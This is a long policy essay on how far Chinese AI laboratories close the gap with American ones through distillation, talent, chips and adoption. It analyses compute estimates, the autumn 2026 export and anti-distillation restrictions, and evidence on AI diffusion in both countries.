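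Reasoning models spread even faster. Several laboratories had one within months of o1, and Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that is right, a team with enough know-how needed little more than the news that the approach worked.

People rebuilt AlphaFold from an outline but couldn't rebuild a £2,000 laser from a journal article. One likely reason is that an AI engineer can test a change by running a program, while a laser builder has to machine a new part. Experience also helps. Collins found that laboratories with more of the right expertise needed fewer visits, and that one British and one French laboratory, both already working on the problem, were at most six months behind the Canadians with an advanced version of the laser. The leading Chinese AI laboratories have similar experience, since they have trained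 many large models and know what to look for.

These routes carry knowledge in both directions. American laboratories also read DeepSeek's papers, and researchers move to richer organisations as well as to poorer ones. Epoch AI therefore doubts that spillovers help followers much more than leaders. Even a follower that knew on release day exactly how a new model worked would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep working during that time.

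How companies divide their computing power gives a rough check on how much know-how reaches them from outside. An experiment tests an idea, usually on a small scale, while a final training run produces the model that the company releases. If a follower could get the leader's recipe from answers, gossip or papers, it could skip most of the experiments and put nearly all its compute into the final run. But according to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) both still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. MiniMax is a useful case because it still ran these experiments even though Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to it.

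The comparison doesn't show how much more MiniMax would have spent on experiments without the answers, and some of the experiments may have been about how best to use those answers. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a follower can rely on the leader's research instead of doing its own.

### Using the leader's model as a researcher

A rival can also use a leading model as a research assistant, without training on its answers. The rival's engineers might ask why a training run keeps crashing or what to try next.

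Distillers need a very large number of answers, but they can keep them and train on them again after they lose access. A laboratory that wants research help needs far fewer answers, so the seller will find its use harder to detect. The laboratory loses that help when it loses access, but it keeps the code and whatever its engineers learned.

This possibility complicates the argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier to copying. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat tacit knowledge as something people embody, which is lost if they don't pass it on. But a model trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of research tasks may also have skills that nobody wrote down, and its owner sells the use of them by the token. A customer could then buy a substitute for some of an experienced engineer's judgement without hiring the engineer or learning the know-how behind it.

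So far, there is only weak evidence that using American models in research helps rivals much. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that frontier companies, which have the best access to these models, had made gains from using AI in their own research that were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected that to change within a few years. Models have since taken on more of the leaders' research, but nobody has published an estimate of how much faster a Chinese laboratory works when its engineers use Claude or GPT. The Reuters documents that AsiaOne describes show Chinese researchers using American models to write code and solve difficult problems. In the projects AsiaOne describes in detail, however, the researchers used the results for distillation, training other models on them.

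The benefit also depends on which other models a laboratory can use. Moonshot's engineers can use their own model, Kimi K3, to help with their experiments, so access to an American model helps them only to the extent that it does this work better. Access would therefore matter most just after the American companies had made a large advance in AI research itself.

### Where the researchers are

Distillation doesn't transfer talent, but it may let a follower manage with fewer people, since copying a model's skill takes a smaller team than discovering how to produce it. Nobody has measured how much smaller. This matters less and less for China, whose shortage of talent is shrinking.

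The best figures on talent come from NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI research conference. The Economist traced the education and employment of almost 4,000 people who wrote 600 randomly chosen papers for the December 2025 meeting. It used the method of two earlier studies. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports the results of those studies.

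| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work or study in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

Only 12 percent of the 2025 authors had started out in the United States. American institutions depend heavily on the Chinese graduates who still come. About 35 percent of the authors at these institutions earned their first degree in China, the same share as earned it in the United States. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Beijing's Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among the 2025 authors, ahead of Google.

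Conference papers are an imperfect measure of who can build a frontier model. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best people in America now work in secretive laboratories that publish little. The table therefore probably overstates China's strength. By other measures, Chinese-trained researchers matter a good deal inside those American laboratories. Of 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5, a list that includes designers and marketing staff, 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution.

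Most of the Chinese researchers who settled in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025, ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three had gone to other countries. The Economist found that the share of foreign-trained Chinese authors who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. Its sample was broader, because it also included people who had finished their degrees more recently, in any foreign country, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed only researchers already established in America. Together, the two studies suggest that America is keeping most of its established Chinese researchers but losing some of the younger ones.

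American companies still pay more. A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and one at DeepSeek earns between $100,000 and $200,000. American pay is about twice as high even after an adjustment for lower prices in China. China's Qiming Plan, which recruits researchers from abroad, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing. Several young researchers who had moved back to China told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the drawbacks, which included long hours.

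One of the ten people who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI. Moonshot may well have distilled American models, as Anthropic and the US agencies say. But its founder had also led widely cited research in America and learned there how such work is done. He could bring that know-how to Moonshot without using any model's outputs, so a count of copied exchanges doesn't include it.

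A country can also manage without researchers returning from abroad. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a degree from outside China, according to The Economist. They could learn from papers and from each other, and they had already built several models.

### Whether copying weakens the people who do it

The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who distilled o1 worried that heavy reliance on distillation would stifle original work. Research on tacit knowledge explains how that could happen. If people learn to train models through trial and error, a team that keeps training on another model's outputs misses that practice. Its models might stay close to the frontier for years while its engineers fell behind, and this would become obvious only when the leader cut off access or the team tried to take the lead.

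Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, has suggested that Americans who want to keep China behind might do well to let some distillation continue. He argues that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. In fact, a student can overtake its teacher with later training, but a company that distills might still get into the habit of waiting for the next model to copy.

DeepSeek's record suggests that companies can avoid this. Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude, but Epoch AI credits it with inventions that show great research taste, including a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. A shortage of chips may even encourage original work, because a small company has more to gain from a risky idea that would save computing power. Distillation probably does most harm to a laboratory that does little else, so the Shanghai researchers' warning seems less urgent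 for the Chinese companies that also run large experimental programmes.

### Answers as data

Part of the leader's data passes with the answers, because the answers can be used as training data. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to find experts in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields, who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Models learn from this material, and their answers contain some of what they learned. Millidge describes the Western laboratories as distilling from human experts, and the Chinese ones as distilling from the Western laboratories and from each other. Millidge suspects the Chinese laboratories prefer models because they are vastly cheaper than experts and give much of the same quality.

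A buyer of answers gets new text from a model trained on the experts' work, not the work itself. That is enough for many purposes, so copied answers replace some of the expert writing that a laboratory would otherwise have to pay for. Anyone who wants the original collections would have to buy them or steal them, as hackers did when they broke into Mercor.

This saving matters in China because the country has no developed industry that sells expert data, as Xu learned on a visit to most of its leading laboratories. One team had given up on Chinese suppliers because the quality was poor. Anthropic counts "plenty of data" among China's strengths, but Interconnected calls the Chinese data advantage a myth, at least for the general knowledge and office work that frontier models need most. Xu and Millidge both think an expert-data industry could grow up in China if laboratories needed one. The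 work requires educated people and money but, unlike making advanced chips, poses no great technical obstacle. If they are right, cutting off American answers would raise Chinese laboratories' costs and delay them for a while, but would not permanently deprive them of this kind of data.

Xu uses the same reasoning to explain why some Chinese companies distil more than others. Independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have few sources of data. Laboratories inside Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can use records from the rest of the company, much as Google can train its Gemini models on YouTube. When Xu wrote, Anthropic had publicly accused only independent laboratories, which fitted this explanation well.

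Anthropic later accused Alibaba's affiliates of making far more exchanges with Claude than the three independent laboratories together. If this is true, even a company with enormous amounts of data can lack the kind it wants. Records of what people buy online, for example, are probably of little use for teaching a model software engineering.

### Data that stays behind

A customer has to supply the prompts. According to Lambert, these are now often the hardest part of a training set to get, especially when they come with a carefully designed environment for later reinforcement learning. For a programming task, that environment might include a copy of a real software project with a fault in it, tools to repair the fault, and tests to check whether the repair works. Claude can show a customer how to repair the fault, but Anthropic doesn't share its own collection of tasks with customers.

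A teacher model can also supply tasks and grade attempts, so its outputs replace some of the missing environments and graders. Somebody still has to check that each task has a solution and that a student model can't pass by cheating. This checking gets harder as the tasks get longer.

User logs are even harder to copy. The seller of a popular model learns from millions of people what they want done, where the model goes wrong and which corrections satisfy them. A rival sees only its own conversations with the model. Those conversations also add to the seller's logs, which is how Anthropic could list the skills that each Chinese company was looking for. Sheehan and Zhuang note that American companies such as Google and Meta have much larger and more varied groups of users worldwide than Chinese companies do. Chinese companies do have rich records, such as ByteDance's videos and the data from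 Xiaomi's devices, and Xu thinks these are at least as good as what Google or Apple has.

Industrial records are the clearest case in which China has the better data. China manufactures so much that its factories and suppliers produce information no American laboratory can match. A Chinese manufacturer could distil general skills from an American model into its own, then train that model on its production records. The Chinese government seems to have something like this in mind, since AsiaOne reports that a January 2026 policy package for AI in manufacturing includes support for distillation. The American company would not get the factory's records in return, and it could learn from the finished model only if the manufacturer sold access to it.

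## How far copying makes up for missing chips

Copying a model's answers can reduce the number of chips a rival needs, but it cannot supply any. How much this helps depends on how many chips the rival lacks and how much of the training work the answers save.

### How many chips each side has

In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Heim put the American share of AI computing power at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent. Epoch AI's estimates from October 2026 are similar. According to a Taiwanese news report on them, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and 78 percent of what companies acquired in the first half of 2026, while China has about 10 percent.

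Heim wrote of a "roughly" tenfold American advantage, but his own shares give a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Epoch AI's shares give about 7 to 1, a figure Dan Wang also uses in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026). In *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan describes a much smaller gap, with the American share at 46 percent and the Chinese share at 21 percent. Wu was speaking of computing capacity in general, which probably includes many ordinary servers of little use for training a frontier model.

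China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, and its average chip does about half as much work as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI attributes this difference to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips. Huawei makes the best Chinese designs. Heim wrote in 2025 that they trailed the best American designs by about four years, and that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

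Even those chips depended on a foreign factory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of the export controls. Heim estimated that the dies gave China as much computing power as about a million H100s, the Nvidia chip from 2023 that researchers use as a unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of about five million H100s, or a quarter of the world's total.

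China also gets chips illegally. When Heim wrote, even the highest estimates of smuggling typically ran to tens of thousands of chips. A year later, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China. One reason to believe that smuggling is large is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including its server and cooling, that is 750,000 to 1.5 million chips.

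These figures are fairly consistent. If the smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, are a third of China's total, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. If Google's five million is a quarter of the world's total, the world had about 20 million. China's share would then be 10 percent, or about 7 percent without the smuggled chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing anything. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Drawing on the technology publication The Information, Cornelißen (2026) writes in the German trade report *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that rented Nvidia chips were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Counts of the chips inside China leave out chips rented abroad, so they understate what Chinese laboratories have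 been able to use.

Money also explains part of the gap. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. A large gap would probably remain even if the United States dropped its export controls.

### The gap between laboratories

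A laboratory trains with the chips it can get, which may be a small part of its country's stock, so Epoch AI compared companies rather than countries in its April 2026 essay. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more.

Part of this tenfold gap comes from how China divides its chips. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of over a million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is about half of the estimated Chinese total. If the Chinese government could give one laboratory half of the country's chips, that laboratory would have about as much compute as Anthropic without copying anything. But the government would have to take the chips from companies already using them and make many different types work together across many sites.

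Epoch AI asked whether existing laboratories could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. It considered original inventions, imitating other companies' methods, and training on a stronger model's answers. It thought the last was the most promising because it helps the follower much more than the leader. Its conclusion, which it called a weak guess, was that copying can get a laboratory close to the frontier across a broad range of skills with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

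### Why single tests exaggerate the saving

Epoch AI's first evidence came from the student models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Comparing their scores with those of ordinary models gives an estimate of how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to do as well. The estimate is several times as much on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and more than a hundred times as much on the MATH contest problems.

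The students and their teacher were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the tests. Contest mathematics requires careful working, which even the small students had learned. Science questions also require knowledge that the small students lacked.

Converting points into compute can also inflate the result. Suppose ten times as much pretraining raises an ordinary model's score by 5 points on one test and by 20 points on another. If copied answers then add 10 points on both, the saving will look like a factor of 100 on the first test and only about 3 on the second:

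10^(10/5) = 100

10^(10/20) ≈ 3.2

The students' gains are the same, but ordinary training raises the first score so little that any other way of raising it looks extremely efficient. Copying also gets credit in this comparison for everything that long reasoning contributes, though a laboratory could have got some of that from its own reinforcement learning.

A company that sells a general model needs it to do well on both kinds of test, so Epoch AI also looked at broader comparisons. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so at equal size this is about a sixfold saving. Epoch AI treats that figure as an upper bound on the effect of copying, because Olmo's developers also improved other parts of the process. OpenAI's mini models plausibly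 have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and do only slightly worse on many tests. Neither case shows how much compute a Chinese laboratory saves by training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that there is no simple conversion between savings in tokens and savings in parameters.

Leaders can also limit how much followers gain from copying. If they sell their strongest models only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, followers have to learn from weaker ones. The student model's size also limits how much it can learn. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

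### A worked example

Take a leader with 10 units of compute and a follower with 1. Suppose copied answers make the follower's training three times as efficient, within Epoch AI's range. The follower can now train as if it had 3 units, so the effective gap in training is

10 / (3 × 1) ≈ 3.3

The follower has made up a good deal of ground and is still far short. It would need a tenfold saving to draw level.

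Copying might not save compute on everything, however. The follower still has to run its own experiments, and its model has to generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning. Write f for the share of the follower's training work on which copying helps, and e for the saving on that share. The overall gain in efficiency is then

1 / ((1 − f) + f/e)

If f is one half and e is 3, the gain is only 1.5, and the effective gap is 6.7. Epoch AI's evidence is mostly about finished models and includes little on experiments, which use most of AI laboratories' compute. However, a laboratory that copies a skill may be able to skip the experiments it would have needed to produce that skill itself, which would raise f.

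| Case | Effective gap in training | Gap in serving users |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | 10 | 10 |
| Copying makes all training three times as efficient | 3.3 | 10 |
| The threefold saving applies to half of the training work | 6.7 | 10 |
| Threefold saving on all training, and the copied model costs half as much to run | 3.3 | 5 |

Every answer takes computing power, however the model learned to give it, so copying narrows the gap in serving users only if it produces a model that needs less computing power per answer. The follower could use the chips it saves in training to serve users, but then it couldn't use them to train a better model. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the Pro version to most customers, as Chris McGuire points out in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Releasing a model's weights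 partly avoids this limit, since anyone with chips can then run the model. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes American computing infrastructure as a platform on which Chinese models spread. Foreign users get the models this way, but the chips remain under the control of their owners and, to some extent, of the US government.

Some forecasters think that even a complete copy would not make up for the missing chips. In the scenario behind AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China steals both the weights of American models and the secrets of how to train them, and still trails by three to six months through 2028. The forecasters reason that a stolen model soon becomes outdated, and the side with more chips is already training the next one. An imagined scenario proves nothing, but the same reasoning applies more strongly to distillation,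 which transfers much less than theft of the weights.

### Whether a shortage of chips makes laboratories more efficient

Many people concluded from DeepSeek, more hopefully for China, that engineers who lack chips find ways to manage without them. This is partly right. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1 is ten times higher. DeepSeek's V4 can handle a million tokens of text at a fraction of the running cost of its predecessor, V3. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times.

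But the leaders can use the same methods. If a new design makes training twice as efficient for everyone, the follower's 3 effective units become 6 and the leader's 10 become 20, so the leader still has about 3.3 times as many. American companies also find their own ways to train more efficiently. McGuire sees V4's efficiency as a sign that Chinese laboratories are keeping pace with advances also under way inside closed American laboratories.

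Some inventions even favour the side with more compute. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves more compute the more a laboratory uses. Laboratories also need a lot of compute to test whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important inventions, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

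The leader can distil its own large models into smaller ones, but it has no stronger model to learn from, so it cannot get the follower's main benefit. A threefold saving from copying therefore narrows the gap, while the same saving from a published method, which both can use, leaves it unchanged.

A new method could still help a follower while it stayed secret. It could also help with a task of fixed difficulty. If an ability takes 5 units of compute and a new method reduces that to 2, a follower with 3 effective units can now reach it, even though the leader has moved further ahead.

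### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the US government restricted both things that Chinese laboratories had been borrowing. The companies acted first. OpenAI and Anthropic stepped up their efforts against distillation from September, according to The Information, as relayed by Cornelißen. They gave worse answers to suspicious requests or passed those requests to weaker models, and Chinese researchers suspected that the answers also contained hidden watermarks.

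The US government's rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau wrote that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computing power abroad (BIS, 2026). For Chinese companies, the licence requirement applies above about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, which is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

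An operator cannot easily avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because data centres that share work as a single system count together, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

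Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, and one insider partly blamed the safeguards against distillation. The company still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule put that in doubt.

Moonshot depends more on rented chips. It expects that losing them entirely would double the six months between its major releases, which would delay Kimi K4 to about the middle of 2027. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work too, and that it had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot was also looking for chips to rent in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

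The order of events helps a little in separating the causes. Z.AI missed a November date, but the rule came into force only on 19 November and gave existing services three months' grace. It can hardly explain the original delay, unless data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away in advance. The safeguards are a more plausible cause, since they had been getting stricter since September. But GLM-5.5 is four times the size of the model GLM-5.4 is built on, and very large models often run late for ordinary engineering reasons. "Partly" could mean anything from a few days of the delay to most of it.

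The forecast that Moonshot's release interval would double is based only on compute and assumes a complete cut-off, which had not yet happened. If the interval grew from six months to a year, the average age of Moonshot's best model would rise from three months to six. So even if each new model were no further behind on the day of its release, users of Moonshot's models would be roughly three months further behind on average.

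The best available estimate of distillation's effect comes from DeepSeek's own researchers. In October, according to The Information, they estimated that Chinese models lagged by three to six months and that the lag could grow to nine months, an increase of three to six, if American companies stopped distillation completely.

Comparing those months with Epoch AI's estimate requires an assumption about how fast the frontier moves. If the effective compute behind the best models (more chips multiplied by better methods) grows tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. If it grows fourfold a year, the factors are 1.4 and 2. The DeepSeek estimate therefore implies that copying reduces the compute Chinese laboratories need by between a third and two-thirds. These factors overlap with the lower end of "several-fold" and are far below tenfold.

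All of these reports rely on unnamed insiders, and some may share sources. Employees of a Chinese laboratory might exaggerate the damage to explain a late product, or play down their reliance on American models. The causes also overlap. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the month's events, writes that supplies of smuggled chips, rented chips and model outputs were all under pressure at once. And since Moonshot could turn to models from Google and Meta, the events of November did not show what happens when a laboratory loses access to every American model worth copying.

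Comparing the two companies may provide better evidence in 2027. Both face the stricter safeguards, but Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips, while Moonshot trains on chips it rents abroad. If Moonshot falls behind Z.AI after February, the loss of compute is the likelier reason. If both slow down by about the same amount, the loss of American models' answers becomes a stronger explanation, though Z.AI is an imperfect comparison because the rule may affect it too.

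The restrictions would also have to last. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group considers it more likely that Washington will settle somewhere between strict enforcement and a bargain with Beijing. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If they find them, the chips that Chinese laboratories give up will go to the American side, which already has more.

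## Whether a copied model brings adoption with it

A company with copied answers and enough chips can run a good model, but it gains little from the model until engineers have connected it to the company's records and machines, and managers have changed how people work. Adoption capacity, a whole economy's ability to do this, cannot be copied from a model's answers. Copying can make adoption cheaper and may replace some of the engineering work, but cheap models help American companies too.

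### What a company needs besides a model

The Chinese government has described in unusual detail what it thinks adoption involves. In January 2026, eight agencies issued the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). An appendix describes the process for manufacturers in more than twenty numbered items.

A company starts by assessing how digital it is and deciding which jobs AI should do. It fits sensors to its "dumb" equipment and upgrades its networks and control software. Next it gathers its data, including design drawings, records of past failures and its staff's operating techniques, and works out how much computing power to buy or rent. It doesn't choose a model until item 14. After that it adapts the model to the job, tries it in real production, connects it to other software and keeps checking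 whether it helps.

Offices also have to prepare before they can use a model. Suppose an insurer wants a model to settle simple claims. The model needs customer records that may be spread across several old databases, and it has to run on the insurer's own machines or on a cloud service that the insurer's lawyers will accept. Claims staff have to learn when to overrule it. Managers have to decide who is responsible for a wrong payment and what the people who used to settle these claims will do instead. Training the model on a million answers from Claude would not do any of this work for the insurer.

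Customers' trust in a teacher model also does not transfer to its student. A bank that relies on Claude has tested it and signed a contract with Anthropic, and it would have to do both again for a model that another company had trained on Claude's answers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, suggests that business customers may prefer American models for political and security reasons, even when Chinese ones are nearly as good and much cheaper.

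### Having a technology and using it intensively

A company that pays for one chatbot subscription and a company that has rebuilt its customer service around a chatbot both count as users of AI. Economists therefore separate the share of people or companies that use a technology at all, a, from the average amount that each user uses it, u. Use per person is

U = a × u

If 30 percent of people in one country use AI for one task a week, U is 0.3. If 15 percent of people in another country use it for five tasks a week, U is 0.75. The second country has half the share of users but two and a half times as much use per person.

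History suggests that u matters a great deal. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) studied how technologies spread between countries over two centuries. The delay before a new technology reached poor countries shrank toward the delay in rich ones, but poor countries fell further behind in how intensively they used the technology. Differences in delay explain a significant part of the widening income gap in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain the widening in the twentieth. An earlier paper by Comin and Mestieri, *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and also found that countries varied more in how much they used a technology than in whether they had it.

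Distillation can shorten the delay before a country gets AI, but it doesn't make people there use it more intensively. If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, most of the economic difference between countries will come from how intensively they use it.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, a study of about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries, gives reason to expect that copying models won't change adoption much. It reports that countries' adoption levels differ about five times as much as their incomes per person, and that countries which rank high on one technology tend to rank high on others. The causes are therefore probably lasting features of each country, such as its schools and its companies' habits, which a new model doesn't change. Adoption gaps did narrow, by an average of 4 percent a year for a typical technology, but at that rate a gap takes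 about 17 years to halve. DeepSeek's researchers, by contrast, put the lag in models at three to six months.

This evidence comes mainly from comparing rich countries with poor ones, and richer countries can use more of everything, so it may fit the United States and China less well. Digital technologies may also differ. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, found that developing economies still use technologies only 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do, but that the gap has begun to narrow for technologies that appeared after 2000. As a digital technology, AI could well follow the newer pattern.

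### Whether China still adopts less well than it invents

Ding called China's weakness in adoption a "diffusion deficit" before Chinese open-weight models became popular. A country has a diffusion deficit if it is much better at producing breakthroughs than at getting its companies to use them. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) used the idea to reassess China's rise, and Ding had already applied it to AI in testimony to the Senate in 2023.

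Microsoft's estimates suggest that the deficit persists among ordinary users. In the second half of 2025, 28.3 percent of working-age people in the United States and 16.3 percent in China used AI, according to the figures Luong cites. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports 26.3 and 15.4 percent from an earlier edition. The gap grew from 10.9 to 12 percentage points while Chinese companies were releasing one cheap, capable model after another. Half a year is a short time, but these figures show no sign that good domestic models were closing the gap in use.

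Leading in AI models has not made the United States a leading user of AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts American use at 31.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates was first at 70.1 percent. Singapore, Norway and Ireland were also well ahead of the United States in the report's earlier edition, and none of them makes the leading models. People in these countries can use AI without their own laboratories having to copy those models.

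The comparison with China is less reliable. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64 who used one of a set of AI websites or apps during the period. The count leaves out AI features inside other software, such as office programs and company systems, and has limited coverage of parts of China. Microsoft bases the estimates partly on anonymised records from Windows devices and adjusts for people on other devices. If the American figure is right, the two countries would be level only if Microsoft had missed about four in ten Chinese users. An error that large is possible.

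Even if the percentages are right and 16.3 percent of people in China use AI, China has more than twice as many users as the United States, because its population is about four times as large. Having more users helps Chinese developers collect feedback and sell services. Productivity depends more on the share of people and companies using AI and how intensively they use it. Microsoft's measure counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day.

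Web traffic is even less useful for comparing the two countries. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93 percent of global visits to leading American and Chinese AI sites in August 2025. In December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. Visitors came from all over the world, so these numbers measure the popularity of each country's products. They also exclude anyone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it on a private server.

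None of these measures covers factories, where China has the most to gain. The government's targets for 2027 include 1,000 industrial agents, 500 typical uses of AI and 1,000 companies to serve as examples for others. Counts like these can include projects that exist mainly for publicity, as Ding said of the hospitals that announced they had installed DeepSeek. Meeting the targets would not show how many ordinary manufacturers had changed how they work.

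Chinese officials describe obstacles similar to those Ding had in mind. Huanqiu's *推动“人工智能+制造”走深走实*, an article on a 2026 campaign to bring models and industrial data together, reports that the organisers want to fix weak support services and a lack of skilled people, tools and standards. Another plan calls for better industrial networks at 50,000 or more companies by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026). A country that had already spread AI through its factories would have less need for such basic work, although governments tend to stress problems they are about to spend money on. The diffusion deficit probably still exists, but the evidence is too thin to say how large it is in manufacturing.

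### How much cheaper models help

Copying can affect adoption most directly through price. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though they scored the same on an index that combines several tests. Luong says Chinese prices are low partly because customers in China are less willing to pay for software. Distillation may be another reason.

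How much a fourfold difference in price matters depends on what else adoption costs. If paying for the model makes up a share m of a project's total cost, cutting its price to a quarter reduces the total by

saving = m × (1 − 1/4)

Cheap models help most where a company has already done the other work that adoption requires. If m is 10 percent, because most of the money goes on sensors, software and training, the project becomes only 7.5 percent cheaper. If m is 60 percent, as it might be at a company that already has its data in order and runs a busy chatbot, the saving is 45 percent.

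Small models may make a bigger difference. Luong cites a paper in which Nvidia researchers argue that small models can handle most of the routine steps in an agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Many small models can also run on modest hardware in a factory, which partly avoids the shortage of chips for serving users.

China's January guidance recommends distillation for this purpose. Item 11 advises companies to train, fine-tune and distill models in the cloud and run lightweight models close to the machines, where they can respond quickly. The item concerns the use of computing power and names no teacher model. A manufacturer could follow it by distilling an open-weight Chinese model, without access to Claude or GPT. Outputs from American models may have improved that Chinese model, but the guidance would work without them.

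The government also subsidises use. The guidance encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and models. Shanghai offers up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) to operators of industrial internet platforms that develop specialised models and other tools for manufacturers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026). Since Chinese models are already cheap, the vouchers suggest that many small companies either still find AI expensive or don't yet see enough use for it to pay even a low price. Cheaper copies would lower the price but wouldn't give companies more uses for AI.

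Luong thinks low prices could start a self-reinforcing process. Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, other developers adapt them, and the laboratories learn from the results. Factories that use the adapted models produce data that isn't on the internet, and this data makes the next models more useful to factories. American export controls restrict the chips needed for frontier training but do little to stop small models from spreading through Chinese industry.

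Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong that uses high-definition cameras on a 5G network to collect images for quality inspection. Using AI on these images reduced equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. The result depended on cameras, a fast network and the factory's own images, none of which the factory could have got by copying a model. The saving is small, and many thousands of factories would have to repeat it to make much difference to the national economy.

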